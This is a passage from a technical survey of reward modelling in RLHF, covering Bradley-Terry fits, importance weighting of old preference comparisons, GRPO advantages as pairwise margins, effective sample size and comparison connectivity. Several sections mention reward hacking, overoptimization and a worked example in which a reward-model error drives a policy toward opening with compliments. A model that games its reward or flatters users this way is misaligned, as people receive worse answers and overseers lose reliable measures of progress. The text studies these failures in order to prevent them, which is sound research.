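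p₊(y|x)·p₋(y'|x) / [p₊(y'|x)·p₋(y|x)].

This splits into one factor for each response, so a Bradley-Terry model fits exactly, with the reward r(x,y) = log[p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x)]. They also prove a converse, that for any preferences that follow a Bradley-Terry model, some dataset with independent winners and losers has the same preference probabilities.

Neither kind of independence implies the other. In the cycle of 80% preferences, the two responses can be independent draws, yet no reward fits. If a large model always wins against a small one, the winners and losers are independent, so a reward fits exactly. But that reward is log[a(y|x)/b(y|x)], which measures how much more typical a response is of the large model. If the large model writes lists 95% of the time, the small model writes them 5% of the time, and the models don't otherwise differ, a list scores 5.9 points above prose even if people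 don't care about style. Pair weights can't change this, because the reward model already fits every pair perfectly.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, measure how much such a feature reveals about the label. If the preferred model's responses have the feature with probability p_c and the rejected model's with probability p_r, guessing the label from the feature alone is correct with probability

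½ + ½·|p_c − p_r|.

For lists, this is 95%. An average over the dataset can hide the problem. If the large model uses more headings in mathematics and fewer in chat, the differences may cancel in the average, but a model can still exploit them within each domain. Drawing each pair from a larger pool of models weakens the link, because the model that uses more lists no longer always wins.

Curci and colleagues trained a model with one billion parameters on the same prompts with different responses. Responses from many models, ranked by a language model, raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.14 points on average. The datasets also differed in how the responses were ranked, but adding more models without a judge still recovered part of the gain for most of the models they tested. Data from a single pair of models did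 better in *Olmo 3*, where a model with seven billion parameters averaged 57.6 after training on it and 55.5 after training on the older data from many models. Combining pairs from the two Qwen models with judged pairs gave an average of 60.4. The style shortcut is therefore a risk, but it doesn't always outweigh the useful signal in such pairs.

Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley-Terry model may be misspecified when the winner is an edited version of the loser, because the two are strongly dependent. Dependence is a warning sign but doesn't prove misspecification, because winner and loser are generally dependent even when people compare two independent draws from one policy and their preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

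Another weakness of edited pairs is that they may not show how two originals compare. Pukdee and colleagues define a measure of connectivity, which is low when two reward functions can nearly agree on all compared pairs and still differ widely on the target. If each response has its own score and each original is compared only with its own edits, the comparisons form separate groups and the connectivity is zero. The data then show only that an edit is better than its original.

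### Estimating the weight for a whole comparison

If nobody recorded how the pairs came about, a developer can't calculate their source probability. Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift*, estimate the weight from examples instead. Their method, IW-DPO, multiplies each DPO loss by an estimate of

w(x, y, y', c) = P_T(x, y, y', c)/P_S(x, y, y', c).

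This is the full importance weight, so it covers changes in prompts, pairs and labels together, and the developer doesn't have to know which of them changed. Besides the large training set, the method needs a small validation set of labelled comparisons from the target. As with any importance weight, the training distribution must cover the target.

A small validation set has far too little data for estimating the probabilities of whole texts. Lodkaew and colleagues therefore run the comparisons from the training and validation sets through the current policy and reduce each one to a summary z of one or two numbers. In IW-DPO-L, z is the DPO loss, and in IW-DPO-R, it is the two rewards that DPO derives from the policy, β·log[π_t(y|x)/π_1(y|x)] for each response. A standard estimator then compares how often each value of z occurs in the two sets, and the ratio becomes the weight. Because training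 updates the policy, which changes z, the method re-estimates the weights during training.

This alternation comes from dynamic importance weighting, an earlier method for classifiers. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) describes it as the solution to a circular problem in which good weights require a well-trained model and training that model requires the weights. According to the paper, no unbiased estimator for such weights is known, but the weighted loss still approaches the right value with more data if the estimated weights approach theirs. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* that the original method requires a lot of computation.

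Reducing a comparison to z also loses information. Even with unlimited data, the estimated ratio is only the average of the correct weights over all training comparisons with the same z:

P_T(z)/P_S(z) = E_S[w(x, y, y', c) | z].

When DPO starts from π_1, every reward is 0 and every loss is 0.693, so all weights are 1 regardless of the shift. They can differ only after training has changed the policy.

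Weighting by loss can also treat a change in the pairs as a change in the labels. Suppose pairs A and B are equally common in training, but the target contains 80% A and 20% B, so the correct weights are 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B. People prefer the left response 73.1% of the time in A and 26.9% in B, while the current policy gives it a margin of 1 in both. The loss is then 0.313 when the left response wins and 1.313 when it loses. The lower loss occurs in 50% of training comparisons and 63.9% of target comparisons, so IW-DPO-L gives every comparison that the left response won a weight of 1.28 and every other comparison 0.72. These weights depend only on which response won, although only the mix of pairs has changed.

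IW-DPO-R can distinguish A from B if their rewards differ, even when the margins are equal. But the rewards don't include the label, so unless the data always list the winner first, it can't give different weights to the two outcomes of the same pair. It would therefore miss the effect of a filter on unanimous votes.

For a separate reward model, a developer could use the model's own loss or scores as z. The scores contain an arbitrary offset for each prompt, which would affect the weights, while the loss depends only on the margin. During reinforcement learning, the validation set would also have to change with the policy, so people would need to label some new responses from π_t before each refit. The product weight requires no new labels, but only because it relies on an assumption about how the old pairs were formed.

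## Which pairs of responses matter during reinforcement learning?

The product weight makes a reward model accurate on pairs of responses from the current policy. But reinforcement learning doesn't seem to compare responses, because the reward model scores each one separately. So it isn't obvious why accuracy on pairs should matter, or which pairs it should matter for.

### The comparison inside a policy gradient

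The pairs appear once we write out the update. A policy gradient changes the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its advantage, which Ackermann and colleagues write as the reward minus the average reward of the current policy on the same prompt. Subtracting an average gives the same result as averaging the differences:

A(x,y) = r(x,y) − E[r(x,y')] = E[r(x,y) − r(x,y')], with y' drawn from π_t.

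The advantage of a response y is its expected reward margin over a second response from the same policy. Suppose a policy writes responses with rewards of 3 and 1 equally often. The mean reward is 2, so the better response has an advantage of 3 − 2 = 1. Its margin over a second response is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, which also averages 1.

An algorithm that subtracts no average still has the same expected update, because the average gradient of log π_t over the policy's own responses is zero. For two independent draws, we can write that update as

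½·E[(r(x,y) − r(x,y'))·(∇log π_t(y|x) − ∇log π_t(y'|x))].

Each pair moves probability towards the response with the higher score, in proportion to the margin.

Algorithms differ in how they estimate the average. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and subtracts the mean of their scores:

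r_i − (1/G)·Σ_j r_j = (1/G)·Σ_j (r_i − r_j).

If four responses score 5, 4, 4 and 1, the mean is 3.5 and the best response is 1.5 above it. The best response's margins over all four, including itself, are 0, 1, 1 and 4, which also average 1.5.

*Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) proves this identity as a special case of a method that weights the implicit comparisons. The method replaces each score with a range and gives a comparison less weight if either range is wide. In one example, three responses have ranges with midpoints of 0.65, 0.53 and 0.43. The middle response has an average margin of −0.007. But the top response has a wide range, so the comparison with it gets less weight, and the weighted average is +0.002. The update then makes the middle response slightly more probable instead of less.

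Because only margins matter, the general level of the scores doesn't affect the update. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that GRPO compares a response with the others sampled for the same prompt, not with an absolute standard of correctness. If all four responses in the example were wrong, the update would still reinforce the one with a score of 5.

The penalty for moving away from the initial policy also affects the update by subtracting β·[log ρ(y) − log ρ(y')] from each margin, where ρ is again the ratio of current to initial probability. A developer can compute this term exactly from the two policies, so it adds no reward model error, and we can set it aside.

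### What dividing by the standard deviation does to small margins

The original form of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. After the division, both groups have advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, although the margins in the second are a tenth as large. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that if seven of eight responses have equal scores and the eighth scores higher, the eighth has an advantage of 2.47 however small its lead. In a group of two, the advantages depend only on the order of the scores. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that the reward part of the objective then reduces to a pairwise preference.

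This does harm when small margins consist mostly of error. Suppose a reward model's errors on individual responses have a standard deviation of 0.5 and are unrelated to the true rewards. In a group of responses whose true rewards have a standard deviation of 1, errors account for 20% of the variance in the scores. In a group where that standard deviation is 0.2, they account for 86%. The division gives both groups advantages of the same overall size, so the second group produces just as large an update, even though its scores differ mostly because of error. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the noise in the gradient estimate that is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

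Leaving out the division has helped in practice. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* reports faster improvement and higher peak rewards without it. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving it out raised both win rates and diversity when the reward came from a Bradley-Terry style model. The division made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise.

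Unless the rewards are rescaled, small margins produce small updates. The variance of the rewards is half the mean squared margin between two draws from the policy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to this variance raised to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time ten times longer. They also show that ranking the policy's current responses correctly is not enough. When they compressed the scores of a perfectly accurate reward model without changing any ranking, training with it raised the true reward more slowly than training with much less accurate reward models that separated the responses better.

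### Better than what?

Margins between two current responses steer the next update, but they don't show directly whether that update improved the policy. If r* is the true reward, the change in its average from one policy to the next is

J(π_{t+1}) − J(π_t) = E[r*(x,y) − r*(x,y')], with y from π_{t+1} and y' from π_t.

This is an average over pairs of an updated and a previous response. In the same way, whether training as a whole has helped depends on pairs of a current and an initial response. Each kind of pair calls for a different weight on the old comparisons:

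| Pair | What its margins determine | Weight on comparisons from π_1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | Direction of the next update | Product weight |
| One from the updated policy, one from the previous policy | Whether the update helped | ½·[π_{t+1}(y)·π_t(y') + π_t(y)·π_{t+1}(y')] / [π_1(y)·π_1(y')] |
| One from the current policy, one from the initial policy | Whether training as a whole helped | Averaged weight |

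For a small update, the first two rows nearly coincide. We can rewrite the improvement as

J(π_{t+1}) − J(π_t) = E[(π_{t+1}(y|x)/π_t(y|x))·A*(x,y)], with y from π_t,

where A* is the advantage under the true reward. If the update only shifts probability among responses that the policy already writes often, margins among those responses are enough to tell whether it helped. After a long stage of training, the updated policy may write responses that the previous one almost never wrote, and comparisons within the previous policy say little about those.

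Even if each update improves on the previous policy, the final policy may not improve on the initial one. In the earlier cycle, people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, each 80% of the time. If the initial policy always answers b, an update to always answering a wins 80% of comparisons with it, and a further update to always answering c wins 80% of comparisons with a. But people prefer b to c, so the final policy loses to the initial one 80% of the time. This can't happen if a true scalar reward exists, because the changes in its average add up from one update to the next.

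Some methods, such as the one in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025), use the reward model to compare each sampled response with a fixed reference answer to the same prompt. The reward model then needs to be accurate on pairs of a current response and a reference answer, which may be very different from pairs of responses sampled from the policy. When the algorithm subtracts the average reward, it still compares current responses with each other, but through their scores against the same reference. If the preferences form a cycle, the choice of reference can determine which of two responses scores higher.

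### Errors that all current responses share

A reward model's score is the true reward plus an error, r = r* + e. The margin between two responses is the difference between their scores, so its error is the difference between their errors. An error shared by all of the current policy's responses therefore cancels when two of them are compared, but not when one of them is compared with a response from the initial policy.

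Suppose the initial policy never opens with a compliment to the user and the current policy always does. People slightly dislike the compliment, which lowers the true reward by 0.5, but the reward model adds 2 points for it. Apart from the compliment, current responses are 0.3 points better than initial ones. The reward model can rank every pair of current responses correctly, because both responses contain the compliment. But a typical current response has a true margin of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 over a typical initial one, so people prefer it only 45% of the time. The reward model calculates a margin of 0.3 + 2 = 2.3 and predicts 91%.

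The error distorted the policy's updates earlier in training, before it cancelled out. When 10% of the policy's responses opened with a compliment, 18% of random pairs contained exactly one such response, and this rose to 50% of pairs when half the responses opened with one. In each of these pairs, the reward model overrated the response with the compliment by 2.5 points, so the updates favoured that response. An update that raised the share of such responses from 50% to 60% would have looked 0.25 points better than it was.

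When 100% of responses contain a compliment, no pairs remain in which only one response has it, so training no longer makes compliments more or less common. Even with a perfect reward model, training couldn't remove the compliment until the policy happened to write a response without one.

Useful reward terms can cancel too. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) examines bonuses that depend on several responses at once. If GRPO samples groups of two and both responses receive the same bonus, the bonus doesn't change the advantages. In larger groups, some responses can earn more from their pairings than others, so part of the bonus still affects the advantages. With the best setting found in a grid search, GRPO reached on average 11% of the optimal objective with groups of two, 89% with groups of four and 96% with groups of eight.

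To detect a shared error, researchers need both the true reward and the reward model's score. The average gap between the two measures the error under a given policy, and a change in that gap equals the error in the reward model's estimate of progress. In the overoptimization experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the gap widened because the reward model's score kept rising while the gold score fell.

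The gap between reward and true quality doesn't have to widen during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model with a reward from a calibrated judge and checked all 25,600 answers sampled in one run against an answer key. The judge's average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 steps. Because this gap was almost constant, it mostly cancels even when the first policy is compared with the last, so the judge's estimate of progress was off by at most 0.02. The judge also scored a correct answer above an incorrect one 95.6% of the time. These answers were either right or wrong, however, and the gap may be harder to keep constant when the standard is human taste.

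### What the product weight leaves open

Now suppose, more realistically, that 2% of initial responses and 98% of current responses contain the compliment. The table shows how much each kind of pair counts when a developer refits the reward model to old comparisons:

| Responses with the compliment | Unweighted | Product weight | Averaged weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 96.04% | 0.04% | 1.96% |
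| One | 3.92% | 3.92% | 96.08% |
| Both | 0.04% | 96.04% | 1.96% |

Only mixed pairs, in which one response has the compliment and the other doesn't, show directly what people think of the compliment. The product weight leaves their share at 3.92% and moves nearly all the remaining weight to pairs in which both responses have it. This is right for the next update, since the current policy produces pairs like these. But a misspecified reward model can reduce its errors on those pairs and still be wrong about how much people like or dislike the compliment.

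The earlier example with three lengths shows the same trade-off in a fitted model. The true rewards of lengths 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 1 and 0. The policies before and after training both earn 0.45 on average, but the average length rises from 1.65 to 2.35. The unweighted reward model has a slope of +0.35, so it scores the new policy about 0.24 higher than the old one. With product weights the slope is −0.35, and the new policy scores about 0.24 lower. The averaged weight gives a slope of 0, so the two policies correctly score the same. But a slope of 0 also gives all current responses the same score, so the reward model can't guide the next update.

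A developer who uses product weights should not take the refitted model's scores as evidence that training has helped. Ackermann and colleagues define accuracy in their two-dimensional example as agreement with the true reward on pairs of samples from one policy. This measure is a suitable test of their weight, but it can't detect an error that all of those samples share.

### As the policy narrows

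Reinforcement learning often makes a policy's responses more alike. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured diversity after each training stage. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the reinforcement learning stage of one model removed 37% of the original pretrained model's diversity. The trained models varied their wording but expressed the same content. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted distinct answers and found fewer during reinforcement learning than when sampling the base model repeatedly. The difference was larger on questions that training hadn't solved.

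Both results include training with automatically checked answers, which rewards agreement on the correct answer. A learned reward might narrow a policy less. With a learned reward, Ackermann and colleagues grouped 20 responses to each of 256 prompts by meaning. They found an average of 11.90 groups after standard training and 11.31 after training with two reweighted refits, so reweighting slightly reduced diversity. These figures don't show how diverse the policy was before reinforcement learning.

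Less diversity doesn't always mean smaller differences in reward, because two similar answers can differ in one important fact. But if the differences do shrink, both people and reward models find the better response harder to identify. Suppose the true rewards of a policy's responses follow a normal distribution, and people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose also that the reward model's errors on individual responses are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 throughout:

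| Standard deviation of true rewards | People pick the better response | Votes needed on a typical pair | Reward model ranks the pair correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.5% | 17 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 63.1% | 54 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 55.6% | 318 | 62% |

For a pair with the average margin, the third column gives the number of votes that would put that margin two standard errors from zero. In the last row, one vote is only slightly better than a coin toss.

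The last column shows that accuracy on current responses can fall from 85% to 62% without the reward model getting worse, so falling accuracy during training doesn't prove harmful distribution shift. To tell whether such a shift or smaller true margins caused the fall, researchers would have to compare accuracy on pairs with similar true margins, or measure the errors in the scores directly.

*RePO* (2025) notes that when all responses in a group receive the same score, every advantage in GRPO is zero and the prompt contributes no reward signal. This happens more often as the policy's outputs become less diverse. When the scores are nearly equal, small differences in wording may decide the remaining margins, and dividing by the standard deviation would magnify those margins.

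Accuracy also depends on where researchers measure it. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs from UltraFeedback and pairs from their initial policy, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Three of the mixtures gave these results:

| Prompts with pairs from the initial policy | Accuracy on the initial policy's pairs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|
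| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |

The first model does best of the three on UltraFeedback but worst on the pairs that steer the first update. Razin and colleagues report that reward models of this type trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found a similar problem with RewardBench2, a public benchmark. For predicting which reward model would improve a policy, accuracy on RewardBench2 was much less useful than accuracy on examples from the policy's training set.

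### Collecting new labels in rounds

Instead of reweighting, a team can ask people to compare two new responses from the current policy, π_t. This avoids large weights and requires no assumption about how people judged the old pairs. But the cost per useful label may grow during training, since close pairs need more votes.

New labels don't automatically remove a shared error. If each round compares only responses from that round's policy, no label directly compares responses from round three with those from round one. The reward model has to infer which are better from features that vary within a round. For example, it could learn what people think of the compliment if half of the responses in round two contained one. But if no responses contained the compliment in round one and all of them did by round two, no pair would compare a response that had it with one that didn't.

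Stiennon and colleagues avoided this gap by also drawing responses from the initial policy, reference summaries and other sources, so that some comparisons could link policies from different stages. These comparisons can be easier to judge than pairs from within a narrow policy. Suppose the rewards within each of two policies have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the current policy is better by 1 point on average. People then prefer the current response to the initial one about 73% of the time, but identify the better of two current responses only 56% of the time. With 400 comparisons between current and initial responses, a team can estimate the 73% win rate with a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points.

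The results of Razin and colleagues suggest that a team can combine pairs from different sources. Using the initial policy's pairs for half of the prompts raised accuracy by 5.3 points, compared with 7.3 points for all prompts, and lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback by only 0.4 points. They didn't test mixtures of pairs from different stages of training, so the best split between current pairs and links to earlier policies is unknown.

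Some methods collect new responses but no new human labels. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, a reward model that was trained once labelled new responses for two further rounds of DPO. The policy's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.6% in the first of these rounds, but only to 13.9% in the second. The reward model's labels may have stopped being useful, or the two-billion-parameter policy may have been near its own limit.

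*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by training the reward model on its own scores. An additional output predicts the current policy's average score on each prompt. Responses that score well above this average become positive examples, those well below it become negative examples, and the method discards those close to it. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, and the policy's win rate on one chat benchmark rose from 51.7% to 54.2%. The method can therefore sharpen distinctions that the reward model already makes. But a shared error raises every score, and the predicted average eventually rises by the same amount. The positive and negative examples then stay the same, so the reward model gets no signal that it is wrong about the compliment.

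## How many comparisons does each weight really rest on?

Weighting old comparisons avoids the cost of new labels, but it makes the fit depend mostly on the comparisons with large weights. If ten of 100,000 comparisons each have a weight of 10,000 and the rest have a weight of zero, the reward model depends on only ten human choices.

### Effective sample size

The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

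ESS = (Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i²,

where w_i is the weight of comparison i. It equals the number of comparisons, n, when all weights are the same. If k weights are equal and the rest are zero, it is exactly k, as *Importance Sampling* (2015) points out. In the restaurant example, 80 weights of 0.625 and 20 of 2.5 give an effective sample size of 64, so the correction costs about a third of the 100 questionnaires.

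Importance weights average 1 over the source, so in a large dataset the effective sample size is about n/E[w²]. The mean squared weight is 1 + χ², where

χ²(p ‖ q) = Σ q(z)·[p(z)/q(z) − 1]²

is the χ² divergence of the target p from the source q. It is the variance of the weights, and it is zero when the two distributions are equal. *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) motivates the formula n/(1 + χ²) with an upper bound on the mean squared error of a weighted average, which is proportional to (1 + χ²)/n.

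For a single response to a given prompt, the weight is ρ(y) = π_t(y|x)/π_1(y|x), and its mean square is 1 + χ²(π_t ‖ π_1). The product weight multiplies two such ratios. Because the two responses are independent draws from π_1,

E[ρ(y)²·ρ(y')²] = E[ρ(y)²]·E[ρ(y')²] = (1 + χ²)².

The averaged weight, ½·[ρ(y) + ρ(y')], has a mean square of only 1 + χ²/2. In the example with three lengths, 1 + χ² is 2.50, so the effective sample size is 40% of n for single responses, 16% for comparisons with the product weight and 57% for comparisons with the averaged weight. In the chat and coding example, the prompt weights of 0.25 and 4 give an effective sample size of 31% of n.

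With many prompts, the mean squared weight is an average over prompts, so a few prompts can dominate it. If the policy hasn't changed on nine prompts out of ten and 1 + χ² is 10 on the tenth, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9. The effective sample size of the whole dataset is then 9% of n.

### A style that was once rare

Imagine a style of answer that makes up 1% of the initial policy's responses and all of the current policy's. Within the style, the relative frequencies of responses are unchanged. The ratio ρ is then 100 for a response in the style and 0 for any other. Among 100,000 old comparisons, we can expect these numbers:

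| Responses in the style | Comparisons | Product weight | Averaged weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 98,010 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1,980 | 0 | 50 |
| Both | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |

The product weight rests on about 10 comparisons and the averaged weight on about 1,980. If people prefer one response 73.1% of the time, the standard error of its estimated margin is 0.71 with 10 comparisons and 0.05 with 1,980. But the two weights emphasize different pairs, and as in the compliment example, only the mixed pairs show directly whether people like the style.

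Ten new comparisons from the current policy would provide as many pairs in which both responses have the style as all 100,000 old comparisons do. A team would need ten million comparisons from the initial policy to get 1,000 such pairs.

Developers can also overestimate the effective sample size when they calculate it from the data. A dataset of 1,000 comparisons has a 90% chance of containing no pair with the style on both sides. If it contains none and the current policy uses another style once in a million responses, every weight is slightly above zero, and the roughly 20 mixed pairs receive nearly all of the total weight. The formula then gives about 20, although n/E[w²] is 0.1. Developers can detect the problem by checking the average weight, which should be close to 1 but is about 0.000002.

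### Small changes over many tokens

The ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so a policy can drift far from π_1 without any visible change in style. *VESPO* (2026), which studies the same weights in reinforcement learning, notes that their variance grows exponentially with response length.

To see how quickly this happens, let the logarithm of each token's ratio vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that a typical token's probability changes by about 10%. For a response of T tokens, log ρ(y) then has a variance of 0.01·T and is roughly normal. Since ρ(y) has to average 1, its mean square is e^(0.01·T). The logarithm of the product weight is the sum of two such logarithms, which doubles the exponent:

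| Tokens per response | Mean squared ratio, one response | Mean squared product weight | ESS of 100,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 36,800 |
| 200 | 7.4 | 55 | 1,830 |
| 500 | 148 | 22,000 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 22,000 | 485 million | 0.0002 |

A pair of 500-token responses is as hard to weight as a single response of 1,000 tokens. An effective sample size below 1 means the dataset is far too small to represent the target. The averaged weight would leave an effective sample size of about 1,340 comparisons for the 500-token responses.

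These figures may be optimistic. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the normal approximation with measured ratios for single tokens while training Qwen3-1.7B. The two agreed at step 10. At step 11, the measured effective sample size fell below half of the batch, while the formula gives about 74% for that step's average log-ratio. Some ratios must therefore have been larger than a normal distribution predicts.

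Developers often track the KL divergence between the two policies, which gives an upper limit on the effective sample size. *Context-aware surrogate modeling* includes the inequality e^KL ≤ 1 + χ². With the product weight, the effective sample size is therefore at most about n·e^(−2·KL), where KL is KL(π_t ‖ π_1). At a divergence of 5, 100,000 comparisons have an effective sample size of at most about 4.5. One of the plots by Ackermann and colleagues covers divergences up to about 80. At a divergence of 20, their 278,496 comparisons would have an effective sample size of at most about one trillionth. In their language-model experiments, they therefore flatten the weights by raising them to a power below 1.

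Reinforcement learning methods can avoid part of this variance. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) corrects the update for each token using only the ratios of the tokens up to that point. A reward model that scores only complete responses can't do the same, because its loss depends on every token in both responses.

### The largest weight and the error bound

Theorem 1 of Ackermann and colleagues limits how much worse the weighted fit, θ̃, can be than the best parameters for the current policy, θ*. If no loss exceeds C and no weight exceeds W, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

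L_{π_t}(θ̃) − L_{π_t}(θ*) ≤ 4W·R_n + W·C·√[(2/n)·ln(2/δ)].

R_n, the Rademacher complexity of the reward model's margins, measures how closely the margins could match random labels on n comparisons. It shrinks as n grows. The proof starts from the same bound without weights. A weight of up to W can make the loss W times as large and W times as sensitive to the margin, so both terms gain a factor of W.

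In the 1% example, W is 10,000. With C = 5, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.043 without weights and about 430 with them. A bound of 430 is useless because the loss can't exceed 5. If R_n shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it does for many models, offsetting a factor of W takes W² times as many comparisons.

The theorem is often too pessimistic because it uses only the largest weight, W. Since the weights average 1, their mean square can't exceed W, so the effective sample size n/E[w²] is at least n/W. The typical error of a weighted average therefore grows no faster than the square root of W. In the 1% example, the effective sample size is exactly n/W, or 10.

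Weights with no upper limit can be harmless. In *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) give an example where the source is uniform between 0 and 1 and the target has density −log x. The weight is also −log x, which grows without limit near zero, so a bound based on W doesn't apply. But the weight's mean square is 2, so the effective sample size is half of n. Liu and colleagues prove that weighted regression converges under a condition that limits the averages of the weights' powers instead of the largest weight.

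### Positive probabilities without data

A language model's softmax output layer gives every response some positive probability, so importance weighting is valid in principle. The weighted loss is correct on average over all the datasets that π_1 might have produced, but a developer has only one of them.

If the style in the example made up one in 100,000 of the initial policy's responses, a dataset of 100,000 comparisons would contain about two mixed pairs. Only about one such dataset in 100,000 would contain a pair with the style on both sides, and that pair would have a weight of ten billion. The correct average therefore combines a great many datasets that lack such a pair with a very few in which one such pair outweighs all the others combined. For nearly every developer, the result is the same as if π_1 could never produce the style.

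### What makes comparisons informative

The effective sample size depends only on the weights, so two datasets with the same weights have the same effective sample size, even if one compares near-duplicates and the other compares very different responses. Pukdee and colleagues identify the true margins and the connectivity of the comparisons as two properties that determine how well a reward model learns to rank responses.

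Margins matter because a reward model ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in the margin is smaller than the true margin. To isolate the effect of margin size, Pukdee and colleagues replaced the true scores in a synthetic task with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which widened the smallest margins. Reward models trained on the new scores ranked responses more accurately, especially with few comparisons.

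Connectivity measures whether the compared pairs could expose an error that matters on the target. For two possible reward functions f and g, let h be their difference, f − g. The connectivity is

λ = min over f and g of E_source[(h(x,y) − h(x,y'))²] / Var_target[h],

where the variance is taken over responses to the same prompt and then averaged over prompts. The numerator is large if f and g predict different margins for the compared pairs. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of the margins is at most proportional to 1/λ if the model can represent the true reward.

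When each response to a single prompt has its own score, the comparisons form a graph whose nodes are the responses. The weight of the edge between two responses is the probability that people compare them. If the target treats all m responses equally, the connectivity λ is m times the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records the edges. This eigenvalue is zero if the graph splits into groups with no edges between them. In the earlier example with four responses, where A–B and C–D each made up 40% of comparisons and A–C and B–D 10% each, λ is 0.8. It would be 2.7 if all six pairs were equally common, but only 0.08 if A–C and B–D made up 1% each.

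For a reward that is linear in fixed features, the connectivity λ is the smallest ratio, over all directions in feature space, of the mean squared difference between compared responses to the variance among target responses. For example, if target lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens and compared responses typically differ by 20 tokens, the ratio for length is 20²/100² = 0.04. Comparing independent draws from the target would give a ratio of 2. Limiting length differences can therefore make the effect of length hard to estimate.

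In the 1% example, the product weight discards the 1,980 comparisons that connect responses in the style to other responses. Suppose an error affects only the scores of responses in the style, with a mean of zero and a variance of V. Its mean squared effect on the margin is 2V when both responses are in the style and V when only one is, which adds up to 10 × 2V + 1,980 × V = 2,000V over the data. The discarded comparisons contribute 99% of that total. If the reward model can represent people's preferences, these comparisons help to rank two responses in the style through their margins over other responses, and it is better to leave the data unweighted. If it can't, they may make the fit worse for the current policy's responses.

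### Connectivity in four preference datasets

Pukdee and colleagues tested whether connectivity predicts accuracy on real data. They took 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and trained a linear reward model on features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The test pairs came from UltraFeedback, with new labels from a strong reward model:

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
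|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP led to better accuracy than the first two datasets despite its smaller margins, which fits its much higher connectivity. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the first two datasets' low connectivity to their focus on safety, whereas UltraFeedback covers more general requests. UltraFeedback has about 60% of SHP's connectivity but led to better accuracy, which they attribute to its larger margins.

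Four datasets are too few to rule out other explanations. UltraFeedback was also the source of the test pairs, and the datasets may differ in label quality, which connectivity doesn't measure. PKU-SafeRLHF matched HH-RLHF with only a quarter of the connectivity.

The synthetic experiments varied connectivity more directly by making the losing responses much worse or much better than average. Both extremes lowered connectivity and accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee high accuracy. Choosing the losing responses to maximize connectivity helped when margins were large and made no difference when they were small. Connectivity is also hardest to estimate when it is low, which is when a warning would be most useful. Repeated estimates varied by less than 1% near the highest values, but by 44% and 96% at the two extremes.

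### Choosing pairs before labelling them

Han and colleagues use a related quantity to decide which pairs people should label. They study DPO and measure how far the trained policy falls short of the best one, counting both its reward and the penalty for moving away from the initial policy. With n comparisons, their upper bound on this shortfall is proportional to

tr(I·Σ⁻¹)/n.

The matrix Σ describes how strongly the margins of the compared pairs depend on each parameter, and the matrix I describes the same for the best policy's probabilities. The trace is large when a parameter matters for the policy but hardly affects the compared margins. Han and colleagues prove a lower bound that contains the same trace and holds for any method of estimating the policy from the same comparisons. Choosing pairs to minimize the trace is therefore a sound goal if the policy can represent people's preferences,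 as they assume. The best policy is unknown before labelling, so in practice they calculate both matrices from the initial policy. They prove that this makes little difference if the two policies are close.

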